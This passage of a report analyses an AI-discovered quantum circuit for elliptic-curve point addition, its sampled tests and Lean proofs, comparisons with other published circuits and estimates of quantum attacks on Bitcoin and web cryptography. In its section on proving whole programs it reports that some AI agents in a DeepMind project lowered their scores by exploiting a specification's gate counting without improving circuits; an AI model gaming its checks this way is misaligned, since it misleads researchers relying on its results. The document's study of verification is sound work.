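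Suppose a circuit failed on exactly 20 of the 100,000 samples, the most allowed for a pass. Its true failure rate, the share of all possible inputs on which it fails, could be somewhat higher than 0.02 percent if the sample happened to contain unusually few failing inputs. But a circuit with a true rate of 0.03 percent would fail about 30 times in 100,000 on average, and would fail 20 times or fewer only about 4 percent of the time. The true rate is therefore below about 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of possible inputs, as in an opinion poll.

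The calculation assumes one circuit tested once on fresh random inputs. If a search submits many candidates, there is a greater chance that a slightly substandard one will pass by luck. The scoring also encouraged borderline candidates, since leaving out work for rare inputs improves the score. But a much worse circuit, with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, would pass only about once in a million attempts.

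Unlike a program that signs payments, Shor's algorithm can tolerate one wrong answer in 5,000, because a wrong sum spoils only the part of the superposition that contains it. The failures add up over the 28 point additions in a full attack, but at this rate the total is still small. The special cases that random sampling misses matter even less, because they are far rarer.

### Stopping after 533 rounds

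Some of the permitted failures are deliberate. The circuit runs 533 rounds of divsteps, although the slowest inputs could need up to 590. (The limit of 741 given earlier is for the original version of divsteps, and a later variant that starts the counter at a different value has the lower limit.) 林 found that the design notes count the rare inputs that need more than 533 rounds as part of the failure allowance.

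If an input needs more rounds than the circuit runs, the circuit gives a wrong inverse. In the earlier example of inverting 3 modulo 7, a circuit that stopped after two of the five steps would still have f at 3, and the number it was tracking would not be the inverse.

Leaving out 57 rounds shortens this part of the calculation by almost a tenth, which is sensible when the worst case almost never happens.

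A proof guarantees that 590 rounds are enough for every input, but the evidence that 533 are enough for nearly all inputs comes only from sampled tests. Those tests also count inputs that run out of rounds, which the design allows, together with any that fail because of a mistake in the circuit. A bug that affected one input in 100,000, for example, could easily go unnoticed.

### What the Lean proof covers

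The Lean proof covers the 590-round limit and the mathematics of recovering past choices. 林 notes that the documentation says the proof does not cover the complete quantum circuit or its gate and qubit counts.

Proving the recovery rules is useful because a formula that failed on one in a billion large numbers would probably pass 100,000 random tests. The Lean proof rules out such failures for the relations it covers.

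The theorem about the numbers would still be true if the Python program that generates the circuit connected a gate to the wrong qubit or cleared a value one round too early. Only the sampled tests would catch such a mistake.

The evaluator also counts the gates and qubits. This is easier than checking correctness, because it only requires adding up the gates and tracking how many qubits are in use. The totals still depend on the rules for what counts as a gate and when a qubit can be reused, and a mistake in those rules could make a correct circuit look smaller than it is.

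Antipov's conclusion that a language model can check its own solutions holds for the recovery formula, but the result for the whole circuit came from the separate evaluator.

### Proving a whole program

A month after the preprint, a Google DeepMind team published quantum programs with Lean proofs of their correctness and resource counts. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg et al., 2026) describes a system in which researchers first write a Lean file that specifies what a program must do. The file has gaps for the program, its resource count, and proofs that both are correct. Teams of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model then fill in the gaps.

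Under each correctness theorem, if the computer starts in a state that meets one condition, every run of the program ends in a state that meets another. For a simulation of a physical system, the second condition can limit the error and require all temporary qubits to return to zero. The proof covers every input the specification allows, so there is no sampling error. It also works for programs that ordinary computers can't simulate, for which large-scale testing is impossible.

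The agents could have cheated by changing a definition or adding an assumption to make the theorem easier to prove. A separate program therefore compares each submission with the original specification before accepting it.

The team applied the system to five problems: searching a list with several queries at a time, computing arcsine, and three simulations in physics and chemistry. None involves elliptic curves, so the proofs do not directly apply to Claude's circuit. Arcsine is the closest to point addition because both are arithmetic that an ordinary computer can test if the circuit uses only suitable gates.

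Shirobokov and colleagues worked on arcsine in two stages. They scored each design by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of T gates. T gates are simpler than Toffoli gates and can be used to build them, but they are also resource-intensive. The best published design scored more than 108 million. In the first stage, the agents used only the testable gates and checked each candidate in seconds, reducing the score to 415,000. In the second, they could also use gates that are hard to check outside Lean, and the score fell to 370,000.

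Nearly all of the 290-fold improvement therefore came from the stage that relied on fast tests, and the second stage reduced the score by a further 11 percent. This suggests that testing was a good way for Gu and colleagues to search for an arithmetic circuit. Proving the finished circuit correct would mainly have added certainty.

Even that certainty depends on the specification. In the DeepMind project, some agents lowered their scores by exploiting how a specification counted Toffoli gates, without improving the circuit. The proofs were valid, but the specification didn't match what the researchers intended and had to be revised. Claude's search also rewarded low counts, so its evaluator could in principle have a similar loophole, although nobody has reported one.

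A specification can also be too strict. For one of the chemistry simulations, the DeepMind specification required the right result even for states that cannot occur in nature, and the agents could not avoid this requirement. Similarly, Claude's 533-round circuit would fail a specification that required the correct sum for every pair of points. If the specification allowed a 0.02 percent failure rate, someone would have to prove how many inputs take more than 533 rounds, which is probably harder than proving that none takes more than 590.

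### Has anyone outside the team repeated the tests?

As of early December 2026, nobody outside the team seems to have published a rerun of the point-addition tests. 林, for example, took the gate count, the qubit count and the "OK" verdict from the team's results file. The team got that verdict by running its own tool on its circuit.

Rerunning the tests would be fairly easy, because the circuit and evaluator are public. A rerun on new random inputs would show whether Claude's circuit had passed by luck, and a larger sample would give a more precise failure rate. By contrast, the circuits behind Google's March 2026 estimate are hidden, but a zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders confirm that the circuits passed a test.

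Neither would reveal a mistake in the evaluator itself, such as a check that overlooks a leftover qubit. To find one, someone would have to rebuild the circuit in separate software, as Papa did with Litinski's. Papa checked the connections between the parts, simulated the circuit on known inputs and compared the gate counts with the published formulas. Papa confirmed the largest term in the gate count but found four faults in the circuit, which had been public for about two years.

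## Where does the factor of 17 come from, and how does the circuit compare with others?

The factor of 17 comes from comparing Claude's circuit with one design that has very few qubits and an unusually large number of gates. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) published that design in July in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*. It takes about 70 million Toffoli gates for one point addition and is listed in the comparison at 838 logical qubits. Claude's circuit takes 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and 935 qubits, or about 17.5 times fewer gates and 12 percent more qubits. Multiplying gates by qubits gives about 3.7 billion for Claude's circuit and 59 billion for the other design, a roughly 16-fold difference.

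Other published circuits have more qubits than Claude's but fewer gates, and some of them also have a lower combined cost.

### Why the low-qubit design has so many gates

Luo and colleagues wanted to find out how few qubits the attack could use. For a prime of n bits, their point addition needs 3n + 6⌊log₂n⌋ + 19 logical qubits. For n = 256, that is 768 + 48 + 19 = 835. The 3n term provides room for three full-length numbers. Two are the coordinates of the point, which leaves room for only one more during the division.

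They fit the calculation into this space in two ways. First, some numbers in the extended version of Euclid's algorithm shrink as others grow, so a circuit can keep both kinds in the same block of qubits and move the boundary between them as it goes. Proos and Zalka outlined this idea in 2003, and Luo and colleagues turned it into a complete circuit. Second, after the circuit has divided y by x, it no longer has to store the old value of y, because multiplying the quotient by x recovers it. The circuit measures the qubits that held y, resets them and uses them as workspace, and later corrects the signs that the measurement disturbed.

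The circuit is so long because the boundary moves. Its position depends on the number being inverted, so in a superposition it is in many places at once. At each step, the circuit needs gates for every position the boundary could have, just as it needs gates for every branch. One inversion takes up to about 229n² Toffoli gates, or 15 million for a 256-bit prime. A point addition runs the inversion circuit four times, including the runs in reverse, and these runs use about 60 million of the total 69 million gates.

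Luo and colleagues acknowledged that several parts of the design "may still admit substantial improvements" in their gate counts. They suggested looking for these with an evolutionary search that uses AI and an automatic checker. Three months later, Gu and colleagues reported a search of that kind.

Large reductions in gate count are also common among circuits with very few qubits. The previous record for a full attack was 1,098 logical qubits, in a design with about 295 billion Toffoli gates. Luo and colleagues needed 24 percent fewer qubits and about 150 times fewer gates. Claude's circuit reduces the gate count by a smaller factor and uses slightly more qubits than the design it is compared with. A factor of 17 is still a large improvement, but it is less surprising among circuits with very few qubits than it would be among circuits that researchers had already optimized for gate count.

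The abstract, formula and comparison table in the July paper all give 835 qubits, so most reports use that number. The 838 in the comparison with Claude's circuit probably comes from a slightly different count, perhaps including a few helper qubits that the formula leaves out. The difference hardly matters, since Claude's circuit has 12 percent more qubits in either case. An older version of the design can cause more confusion. According to PostQuantum, a website on quantum security, the July paper replaced an April version that needed room for five full-length numbers, which alone would take 1,280 qubits.

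### Gates for one addition and gates for a full attack

Luo and colleagues' design uses 70 million Toffoli gates for a single point addition. Google's March 2026 paper also gives a figure of 70 million, but for a full attack, including all of its point additions and table look-ups. Google's figure is not comparable with Claude's 4.0 million, which is for only one of the attack's 28 point additions, even though the ratio between them is also about 17.

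Luo and colleagues put a full attack with their low-qubit design at 2³⁰·⁸⁸ Toffoli gates, or about 2 billion. They put the Google design with the fewest gates at 2²⁵·⁹⁴, or about 64 million, which is within Google's rounded limit of 70 million. One point addition in the low-qubit design takes slightly more gates than Google's entire attack.

The factor of 17 compares only the gate count of Claude's circuit with that of the design by Luo and colleagues, which was not the best one available. Google's point additions already had 2.1 to 2.7 million gates in March, fewer than Claude's, although they need at least 240 more qubits. Antipov therefore overstates the result in a headline saying that Claude Mythos cut the resources needed to break cryptography by a factor of 17.

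### Published circuits side by side

The following table gives the counts and the combined cost for one point addition with 256-bit numbers.

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) | Combined cost (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | 69 | 58 |
| Claude | 935 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
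| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits, any prime | 1,192 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates, any prime | 1,446 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

No circuit in the table has both fewer qubits and fewer gates than Claude's. Claude's has 20 percent fewer qubits than Google's 1,175-qubit circuit, for example, but 49 percent more gates.

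The circuit does less well on combined cost, the score used in Claude's search. Its 3.7 billion is 39 percent higher than the 2.7 billion of Schrottenloher's 1,446-qubit circuit, and also higher than both of Google's circuits. It is 8 percent lower than the better of Schrottenloher's two circuits that work for any prime.

The improvement could therefore be a factor of 17, a factor of 16, a few percent or nothing, depending on the measure and which earlier circuit it is compared with. This is a good reason for Gu and colleagues to report a better trade-off instead of a single factor. A better trade-off means that, for some number of qubits, a circuit can now use fewer gates than before, even if designs with many more qubits still have the lowest gate counts.

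The factor of 17 is also for a complete point addition, so better multiplication or other arithmetic could change it even if the inversion method stayed the same.

### The ECDSA.Fail competition

The ECDSA.Fail competition uses the same score as Gu and colleagues. Eigen Labs, a blockchain company, started it at the end of May 2026 with a circuit of 2,715 qubits and 3,960,753 gates. That circuit has almost the same number of gates as Claude's but nearly three times as many qubits.

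By 26 July, participants had a circuit with 1,151 qubits and 1,299,453 gates, about half as many gates as in Google's 1,175-qubit circuit. *ECDSA.Fail* reports that the product of qubits and gates fell 86 percent, from 10.75 billion to 1.50 billion. The leading entry on 12 November, as cited in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, had 1,227 qubits and 722,917 gates, for a product of 0.89 billion. It has 31 percent more qubits than Claude's circuit and less than a fifth as many gates.

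Participants mostly worked through AI agents. A typical team had agents read papers, propose changes, write the code and run the tests, while people chose which designs to pursue and stepped in when progress stopped. Some teams used models from different companies and had the agents check one another's conclusions. Every accepted circuit was public, so the next team could start from it. More than 400 improvements were accepted in the first eight weeks.

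Some of the most important ideas still came from people. The efficient circuits depend on the record-and-replay method, which Khattar and colleagues had introduced for a different problem and Schrottenloher adapted to elliptic curves in early June. According to *ECDSA.Fail*, the competition's records contain no case of an agent making that connection independently, although agents quickly built and improved the method after Schrottenloher published it. The organisers note that the competition was only days old and that participants had not yet developed good tools for searching the literature, so the lack of such a case is weak evidence of what the models could have done. Claude's recovery of past choices in divsteps is a better example of a model contributing a new idea.

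The competition also provides a fairer test of Claude's circuit than the comparison with Luo and colleagues, because it had a separate category for circuits with few qubits. These were some of the best results at the end of July:

| Logical qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) |
|---|---|
| 825 | 489 |
| 948 | 54.8 |
| 980 | 28.8 |
| 1,133 | 1.46 |
| 1,151 | 1.30 |

The number of gates rises about twentyfold as the number of qubits falls from 1,133 to 980. The circuits with more than 1,100 qubits use record and replay. Those with fewer than 1,000 have no room for the record, so they use a register-sharing method related to that of Luo and colleagues. *ECDSA.Fail* suggests that the jump may come from the change of method and that a hybrid or undiscovered design could fill the gap.

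Claude's circuit fills the gap between the two older groups, perhaps because it stores some choices and recovers others, a compromise between keeping a full record and keeping none. It has fewer qubits than either the 948-qubit or the 980-qubit circuit, with almost 14 times fewer gates than the first and about seven times fewer than the second. These comparisons are better evidence of an improvement than the factor of 17, because the gate reductions don't require extra qubits.

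### The 893-qubit circuit

However, a competition entry had also filled the gap by the time Gu and colleagues posted their preprint on 15 October. Ivezic (2026) had described the entry, which adds points on secp256k1 with 893 logical qubits, a day earlier in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*.

Ivezic reports that the 893-qubit circuit stays within Google's published limit on Toffoli gates. Google published a limit for each of its two circuits, about 2.7 million and 2.1 million per point addition. Both are well below the 4.0 million for Claude's circuit, so the 893-qubit circuit uses fewer qubits and fewer gates than Claude's whichever limit applies. Its qubit count multiplied by its gate count is at most about 2.4 billion, roughly a third lower than Claude's.

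Claude's circuit was therefore probably already behind the trade-off frontier when it was published, at least by each group's reported counts. Gu and colleagues could hardly have included a result from the day before, and the 53-hour search had ended by then. The timing doesn't make Claude's method less original, but the 935-qubit circuit should not be described as the best available.

The best designs were also changing quickly. In July, a competition circuit with 948 qubits needed 55 million gates, and by October one with 893 qubits needed fewer than 3 million. Two groups found large improvements for small machines within the same few months, and AI models did much of the work for both.

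According to quantumzeitgeist, a company called WarpSpeed announced a circuit with 1,205 qubits and 993,181 Toffoli gates. The company said that a zero-knowledge proof certified the product of these two numbers, 1.20 billion. WarpSpeed described the circuit as substantially more efficient than the competition's leading entries, but the leading entry on 12 November had a product about a quarter lower.

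### How similar are the counts?

These numbers come from several groups that do not all count the same way, and some of the differences in counting are large enough to change the order of the table. *ECDSA.Fail* warns that its comparisons with Google and Schrottenloher give context and do not prove that one circuit is better in every respect, and the same caution applies to Claude's circuit.

**Special primes.** The prime for secp256k1, 2²⁵⁶ − 2³² − 977, is very close to a power of two, which makes wrap-around arithmetic easier. A similar shortcut works in decimal for the prime 97, which is close to 100. Dividing 100 by 97 leaves a remainder of 3, so 512 reduces to 5 × 3 + 12 = 27 without long division. For the prime 61, the remainder is 39, so the same step gives 5 × 39 + 12 = 207, which needs further reduction.

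In Schrottenloher's results, the circuits that work for any prime have about 50 percent more Toffoli gates than those for secp256k1 with the same number of qubits. Google's circuits and those in the competition are all for secp256k1, while the formulas from Luo and colleagues apply to any prime.

Gu and colleagues describe their architecture as a general method for prime-field inversion, and nothing in divsteps requires a special prime. If the count of 4.0 million is for a circuit without the shortcuts, the fair comparison is with Schrottenloher's circuits for any prime, and Claude's has the lowest combined resource use of the three. If the circuit does use the shortcuts, the fair comparison is with the secp256k1 versions, which have lower combined resource use. Whether it uses them also affects the comparison with the 893-qubit circuit. If it doesn't, adding them with a saving as large as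 Schrottenloher's would bring Claude's gate count close to Google's limit of 2.7 million, although the circuit would still have more qubits.

In the competition, the evaluator supplies the second point, the one added to the running total, as ordinary numbers, so it takes up no qubits. A full attack of the kind that Google and Schrottenloher consider has to look this point up for many table positions at once, so its coordinates are quantum data too.

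The organisers of ECDSA.Fail adapted their best July circuit to work with such a table. The new version has 1,162 qubits instead of 1,151, and its gate count is 30 percent higher, at about 1.68 million instead of 1.30 million. Schrottenloher's published counts include the arithmetic that works with a looked-up point but leave out the look-ups. Adding the look-ups takes 16 more qubits and about 197,000 more gates, which brings the 1,446-qubit circuit to 1,462 qubits and 2.06 million gates.

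Two points have four 256-bit coordinates, which would take 1,024 qubits to store. Claude's circuit has only 935, so it can't hold both points in full at once. The second point must be supplied as ordinary numbers, as in the competition, or loaded a piece at a time. If it is supplied as ordinary numbers, the competition circuits are the closest match, and Google's and Schrottenloher's figures include some work that Claude's doesn't. If the 893-qubit circuit needed the same additions as the July circuit to work with a table, it would have about 904 qubits and at most 3.5 million gates, still fewer of both than Claude's circuit has without them.

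**Average and total gates.** A circuit can clear a temporary qubit by measuring it, and may then have to run more gates depending on the random outcome. The competition counts the average number of gates run, so a gate that runs half the time counts as half a gate. Luo and colleagues give an upper limit on the total number of gates in the circuit. A circuit's total can be much higher than its average if many gates are conditional.

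If Claude's figure of 4,006,673 is a total, its average could be lower, and the competition's lead would be smaller than it looks. The average would have to be about a third lower than that total to match the upper limit for the 893-qubit circuit.

**Permitted failures.** Claude's circuit may fail on up to 20 of 100,000 random inputs. Schrottenloher's circuits had no failures on 10,000 random inputs, but the smaller sample gives a less precise result. Both tests support the same limit with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below about 0.03 percent. There is no sign that a looser standard explains either circuit's low gate count.

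The competition's standard is looser in practice. An entry must pass all 9,024 tests, but the evaluator chooses the test inputs using a code calculated from the circuit. Participants can add pairs of operations that cancel out, which changes the code and therefore the tests, and repeat this until the circuit passes. *ECDSA.Fail* describes this practice and reports a separate check of the 1,151-qubit circuit on 100,000 independent inputs. The circuit failed on about 192 of them (0.192 percent), almost ten times as many as the test for Claude's circuit allows.

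An error rate of 0.192 percent does little harm to Shor's algorithm, but it would have made the July circuit fail Claude's test. Its designers could make it more accurate by adding some gates, but they would probably not need to triple the count to 4.0 million.

Luo and colleagues' design is exact for every input it is meant to handle, including those that take longest. Claude's circuit stops early, but this saves only about a tenth of its divsteps rounds, so it explains very little of the 17-fold difference in Toffoli gates.

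## What does the circuit change in estimates of the quantum threat?

Gu and colleagues give gate and qubit counts for a single point addition. Their abstract gives no estimates for a full attack, physical qubits or running time. Any judgment of what the circuit changes therefore has to start from other groups' estimates, which were made with other circuits.

*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, a paper led by the French quantum computing company Alice & Bob, lists three fairly independent ways to make an attack smaller or faster: a better algorithm, better hardware and better error correction. Claude's circuit improves only the algorithm.

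### What a point-addition circuit leaves out

A full attack also needs table look-ups and a Fourier transform. These add few Toffoli gates but can take up a larger share of the running time on a real machine. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, worked out a complete attack on secp256k1 for a trapped-ion computer, whose qubits are single charged atoms. They all work at IonQ, which builds such computers. Marin Ivezic, a security consultant who writes for PostQuantum, reviewed the design in September (Ivezic, 2026, *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions*). Table look-ups take about a third of the attack's running time, and the multiplications at the centre of each point addition take 61 percent. Making the multiplications twice as fast would therefore shorten the attack by about 30 percent.

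A Toffoli count also leaves out many simpler operations. The IonQ attack has about 75 million successive layers of measurements but only about 40 million Toffoli gates, so at least 35 million layers contain no Toffoli gate.

Error correction determines how many physical qubits the attack needs. The machine repeatedly measures groups of physical qubits for signs of errors, and an ordinary computer, called a decoder, uses the results to work out which errors have occurred. If too many errors occur at once, the decoder misidentifies them and the stored information is lost. Larger groups can tolerate more errors. In the IonQ design, each block of memory may fail only about once in 100 billion rounds of checking.

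Other physical qubits hold no data. Some move information between distant parts of the machine, and others prepare the special states that Toffoli gates use up. The IonQ machine has four factories that prepare these states, and together they produce one about every 28 milliseconds. A Toffoli gate takes 29.5 milliseconds. If each of the 75 million layers takes that long, the circuit runs in 25.7 days.

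That is the time for one attempt, which may fail. Häner and colleagues' best estimate of the chance of success is 63 percent, or 41 percent if they use the lower limit they can prove for the algorithm. Ivezic calculates that recovering one key would take about 41 days on average at the higher figure and up to 63 days at the lower.

### Estimates for four kinds of machine

Google's March 2026 estimate is for superconducting qubits, which are small electrical circuits kept close to absolute zero. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimates that an attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about 20 times fewer than earlier estimates, and would take a few minutes. The estimate assumes that about one operation in 1,000 goes wrong and that each qubit interacts only with its neighbours on a flat chip.

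The smallest estimate comes from Oratomic, a Californian start-up that works with neutral atoms held in place by light. Physics World reports that the company's most compact design would need 10,000 atoms and about three years to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. A faster design would need 26,000 atoms and 10 days. The machine can move its atoms during a computation, which suits the newer error-correcting codes.

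Alice & Bob's October estimate uses cat qubits, a kind of superconducting qubit designed to make one type of error, the bit flip, extremely rare. Most of the error correction then deals only with the other type, the phase flip. The company estimates that an attack on secp256k1 would take 29,588 cat qubits and about an hour. It calls this a rough upper limit because it reused operations designed for attacking RSA, an older public-key method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

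| Estimate | Qubits | Curve | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March | Superconducting | secp256k1 | Fewer than 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Oratomic, March, compact | Neutral atoms | 256-bit | About 10,000 | About 3 years |
| Oratomic, March, faster | Neutral atoms | P-256 | About 26,000 | About 10 days |
| IonQ, September | Trapped ions | secp256k1 | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |
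| Alice & Bob, October | Cat qubits | secp256k1 | 29,588 | About 1 hour |

The curve P-256 secures many web connections. Its prime lacks the convenient form of secp256k1's prime, so the rows are not exactly equivalent.

To break a 2,048-bit RSA key, Alice & Bob's machine would need 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Oratomic's 10,000-atom machine would need 120 years, 40 times as long as it would need for an elliptic-curve key.

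The estimates from Google, IonQ and Alice & Bob can all use similar logical circuits, with about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 to 70 million Toffoli gates. Yet the physical machines differ in size by a factor of up to 25 and in running time by a factor of about 2,000, mostly because of different assumptions about hardware and error correction. A 20 or 50 percent change in a logical circuit is small by comparison.

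The IonQ estimate also shows how much error correction can contribute. Häner and colleagues reduced the Toffoli count of the full attack from about 58 million to 39 million by improving the circuit. They also redesigned how their machine carries out a Toffoli gate, which made each one 31 times faster. They calculate that IonQ's earlier general-purpose design would have needed at least 411 days.

### Which keys a slow machine could attack

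Running time affects which keys are at risk. A Bitcoin payment can reveal the payer's public key, and the network takes about 10 minutes on average to confirm the payment. An attacker who recovered the private key within that time could redirect the money. Half of the quantum computation depends only on the curve, so Google's machine could do that half in advance and finish the rest about nine minutes after the public key appeared.

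A machine that takes days or weeks can't do this, but it can attack keys that have been public for a long time, such as those of reused Bitcoin addresses and of Ethereum accounts that have sent a payment. Early Bitcoin outputs that contain the full public key hold more than 1.7 million bitcoins, according to Google's figures. Slow machines also threaten recorded internet traffic, since an attacker who has stored an encrypted conversation can take months to recover its key.

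Claude's circuit has fewer qubits than Google's but more gates, so it would be more useful for this slower kind of attack. It does not lower the nine-minute estimate.

### The distance from today's machines

Google's best processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits. IonQ's current commercial machines have around 100. The largest array of neutral atoms, built in the laboratory of an Oratomic co-founder, comes closer to 10,000, with 6,100, but nobody had used it for computation as of Physics World's report.

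*ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) puts the record for logical qubits at about 96, set by QuEra in January 2026. Claude's circuit needs nearly ten times that number. The gap is larger than this ratio, because a quantum computer would also have to run many millions of Toffoli gates almost without error. Ivezic calls the number of qubits the least demanding part of the comparison.

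The IonQ estimate depends heavily on its assumed error rate of one in 10,000 for operations on two qubits. Researchers at the company have measured a slightly better rate, but only on two ions, while the estimate calls for 19,397 ions running for 26 days. Ivezic used the paper's formula to calculate that the memory would fail in 89 percent of runs at 1.5 errors in 10,000, and almost always at two in 10,000. These figures are pessimistic because the formula treats every memory block as full for the whole run. A stronger error-correcting code could also reduce failures, but it would need more ions.

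IonQ plans to have 10,000 physical qubits in 2027 and 20,000 in 2028, which led to some headlines suggesting that quantum computers could break Bitcoin's cryptography in 2028. But IonQ promises a logical error rate below one in 10 million for that year, while the attack design needs about one in 100 billion. The company has also said that it will scale up by connecting smaller systems, whereas the attack design is one continuous grid.

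The other estimates also depend on untested hardware. For Alice & Bob's main target, RSA, a cat qubit would have to go about 100 years between bit flips. A much smaller test calculation would need about two months between flips, still far longer than anyone has measured. Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, told Physics World that Oratomic's compact design mostly combines features that laboratories have demonstrated separately, but the faster design needs future innovations.

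### Do fewer logical qubits mean proportionally fewer physical ones?

In October, Ivezic examined a claim that the 893-qubit competition circuit cuts the number of physical qubits by 25 percent. The circuit has 24 percent fewer logical qubits than Google's 1,175-qubit circuit, so the claim seems to depend on physical qubits falling in proportion to logical ones. They would if each logical qubit required a fixed number of physical qubits and the machine used no physical qubits for anything else.

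In the IonQ design, the memory blocks contain about 14,300 of the 19,397 ions, or roughly three-quarters. The rest make special states in factories, carry information or serve as spares. A circuit with fewer logical qubits would need fewer memory blocks, but not necessarily fewer factories.

Alice & Bob's results show that a fixed ratio of physical to logical qubits can be misleading. Their circuits for attacking RSA and the elliptic curve secp256k1 have almost the same number of logical qubits, 1,433 and 1,462, but the elliptic-curve attack needs 31 percent more physical qubits. Part of the difference may disappear once the elliptic-curve version is optimized. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* also notes that multiplying the number of logical qubits by an average ratio poorly estimates the qubits needed for routing.

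If a circuit saves qubits by adding gates, every remaining logical qubit also has to survive a longer run. In June, before Claude's circuit existed, Ivezic (2026), in *Why the Quantum Attack on ECC Keeps Getting Cheaper*, compared this to folding the same attack into a narrower and longer shape. The machine would be smaller, but it would have to run longer without a serious error, and its decoder would have to keep up throughout. Ivezic considers continuous operation and fast decoding to be among the abilities furthest from being demonstrated.

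This argument applies to Claude's circuit when it is compared with Google's smaller one, because some of the qubits saved could be used to protect a longer computation.

Compared with the design by Luo and colleagues, the circuit would mainly save time. It uses slightly more logical qubits but about 17 times fewer Toffoli gates, so the computation would probably be much shorter, though the Toffoli count alone isn't enough to calculate by how much. The number of physical qubits would fall by far less than a factor of 17. Each increase in the size of an error-correcting code lowers the failure rate by a large factor, so a much shorter computation needs only slightly smaller codes.

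A full estimate would need a version of the circuit that works with looked-up points, a layout for a particular machine and a schedule for every operation. Häner and colleagues needed 70 pages to do this for their circuit.

### Where the savings could stop

Ivezic argued in June that the resources needed to attack elliptic curves were approaching two limits. One is the number of qubits needed to store the attack's running total, which is a point on the curve. A point has two coordinates, which take up 512 qubits on a 256-bit curve. Claude's circuit uses 423 more qubits than this minimum, all as scratch space.

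The limit of 512 applies only to circuits that store both coordinates in full. For a given x coordinate, the equation of the curve allows only two values of y, so a circuit that stored only x could in principle use about half as many qubits for the point. Nobody knows whether this can be done practically in Shor's algorithm. In July, after the 835-qubit design came out, Ivezic wrote that 512 was "not a hard floor" and that no published number showed where the reductions had to stop.

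The other limit is the number of gates, which grows roughly with the cube of the key length. A longer key needs more point additions, and each multiplication within them takes a number of gates that grows roughly with the square of the key length. Doubling the key length therefore makes the attack about eight times longer. Ivezic concluded that circuit designers could only reduce the constant factor in that growth and that large improvements were mostly over.

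That conclusion is plausible for current methods, but it is not a proven limit. Some multiplication methods have a gate count that grows more slowly than the square of the numbers' length, although they tend to help only with longer numbers. Cubic growth with key length also doesn't determine how small the constant factor can get for 256-bit keys.

Developments since June have partly supported the forecast. Among circuits with more than 1,100 qubits, the best product of qubits and gates in the ECDSA.Fail competition fell steadily, by about 40 percent between late July and mid-November. Claude's circuit and the 893-qubit entry brought much larger improvements among circuits with fewer than 1,000 qubits, but earlier designs in that range had unusually high gate counts. The product for Claude's circuit is now less than 20 percent higher than for Google's smaller circuit. This fits the idea that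 the same attack can use fewer qubits in exchange for a roughly proportional increase in gates. July's low-qubit circuits did not fit that idea, because their products were many times higher.

Craig Gidney, a Google researcher who designed several of the leading attack circuits, had expected the 835-qubit design to need 100 times more Toffoli gates than it did. He pointed out that the design was exact, which Ivezic took to mean that allowing a few wrong answers would probably reduce the gate count further. Claude's circuit does allow a few wrong answers, but most of its reduction must have come from its different inversion method, so the experts had not identified all the remaining ways to reduce the gate count.

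### How commentators read the October result

Anthropic presents the result as good news for useful quantum computing and says practical machines could arrive sooner. That statement refers to all eight circuits and to the resources that "useful applications require". The claim is reasonable for chemistry or optimization if those circuits hold up. Extending it to code-breaking would require an estimate of the full attack, which Anthropic's summary does not include.

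Antipov's article is more careful than its headline about a 17-fold cut, and mentions both the extra qubits and the unsolved hardware problems. The IonQ paper had received similar headlines a month earlier. Several outlets wrote of breaking Bitcoin in 26 days but left out that 26 days was the time for one attempt on a machine nobody has built.

Of the three readings, that of 林 is closest to the published evidence, because it does not depend on a single baseline.

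In a note that is evidently about the preprint by Gu and colleagues, Khattar and colleagues at Google call its results strong. They say the results show how effective it is to pair fast checking with an AI search. They also say they have already improved further on the three tasks that both groups studied, none of which involves elliptic curves.

Ivezic's analyses from June, July and September are about similar circuits, and the mid-October one is about the 893-qubit entry. Their reasoning about hardware also applies to Claude's circuit, but none of them was written in response to it.

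### When to replace elliptic-curve cryptography

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and is meant to withstand attacks by quantum ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024. Before the October circuit appeared, Google had already announced a 2029 deadline for moving its major systems to post-quantum cryptography.

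No commentator on Claude's circuit proposes a new date because of it. Those who wrote about the other estimates mostly say organisations should start now anyway. Lily Chen, a cryptography expert at NIST, told Physics World that starting today is "a necessary risk management strategy". Alice & Bob's paper calls for an immediate effort using hybrid schemes, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

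Ivezic, whose firm advises organisations on quantum security, argues that they should base their schedules on how long their data must stay secret, how long replacing their encryption will take and which legal deadlines apply, rather than on predictions of when a code-breaking machine will arrive. Suppose a hospital needs five years to replace its systems and must keep its records secret for ten years after that. If someone is already recording its encrypted traffic, the hospital is too late unless a code-breaking machine is more than 15 years away. A circuit that brought the machine forward by a year would change the decision only for organisations with less than a year to spare.

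Ivezic wrote that the 835-qubit design, the baseline for the factor of 17, showed the algorithms were advancing but "does not move a date". The same seems true of Claude's circuit, which was probably not the best available when it came out. The combined progress of 2026 is a stronger reason for urgency, since several teams reduced the requirements on different kinds of hardware. Cryptocurrencies have a particular problem because their users have to agree on new signatures and address formats, which can take years, while circuit designers publish improvements every few months.

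### The announcements of November and December

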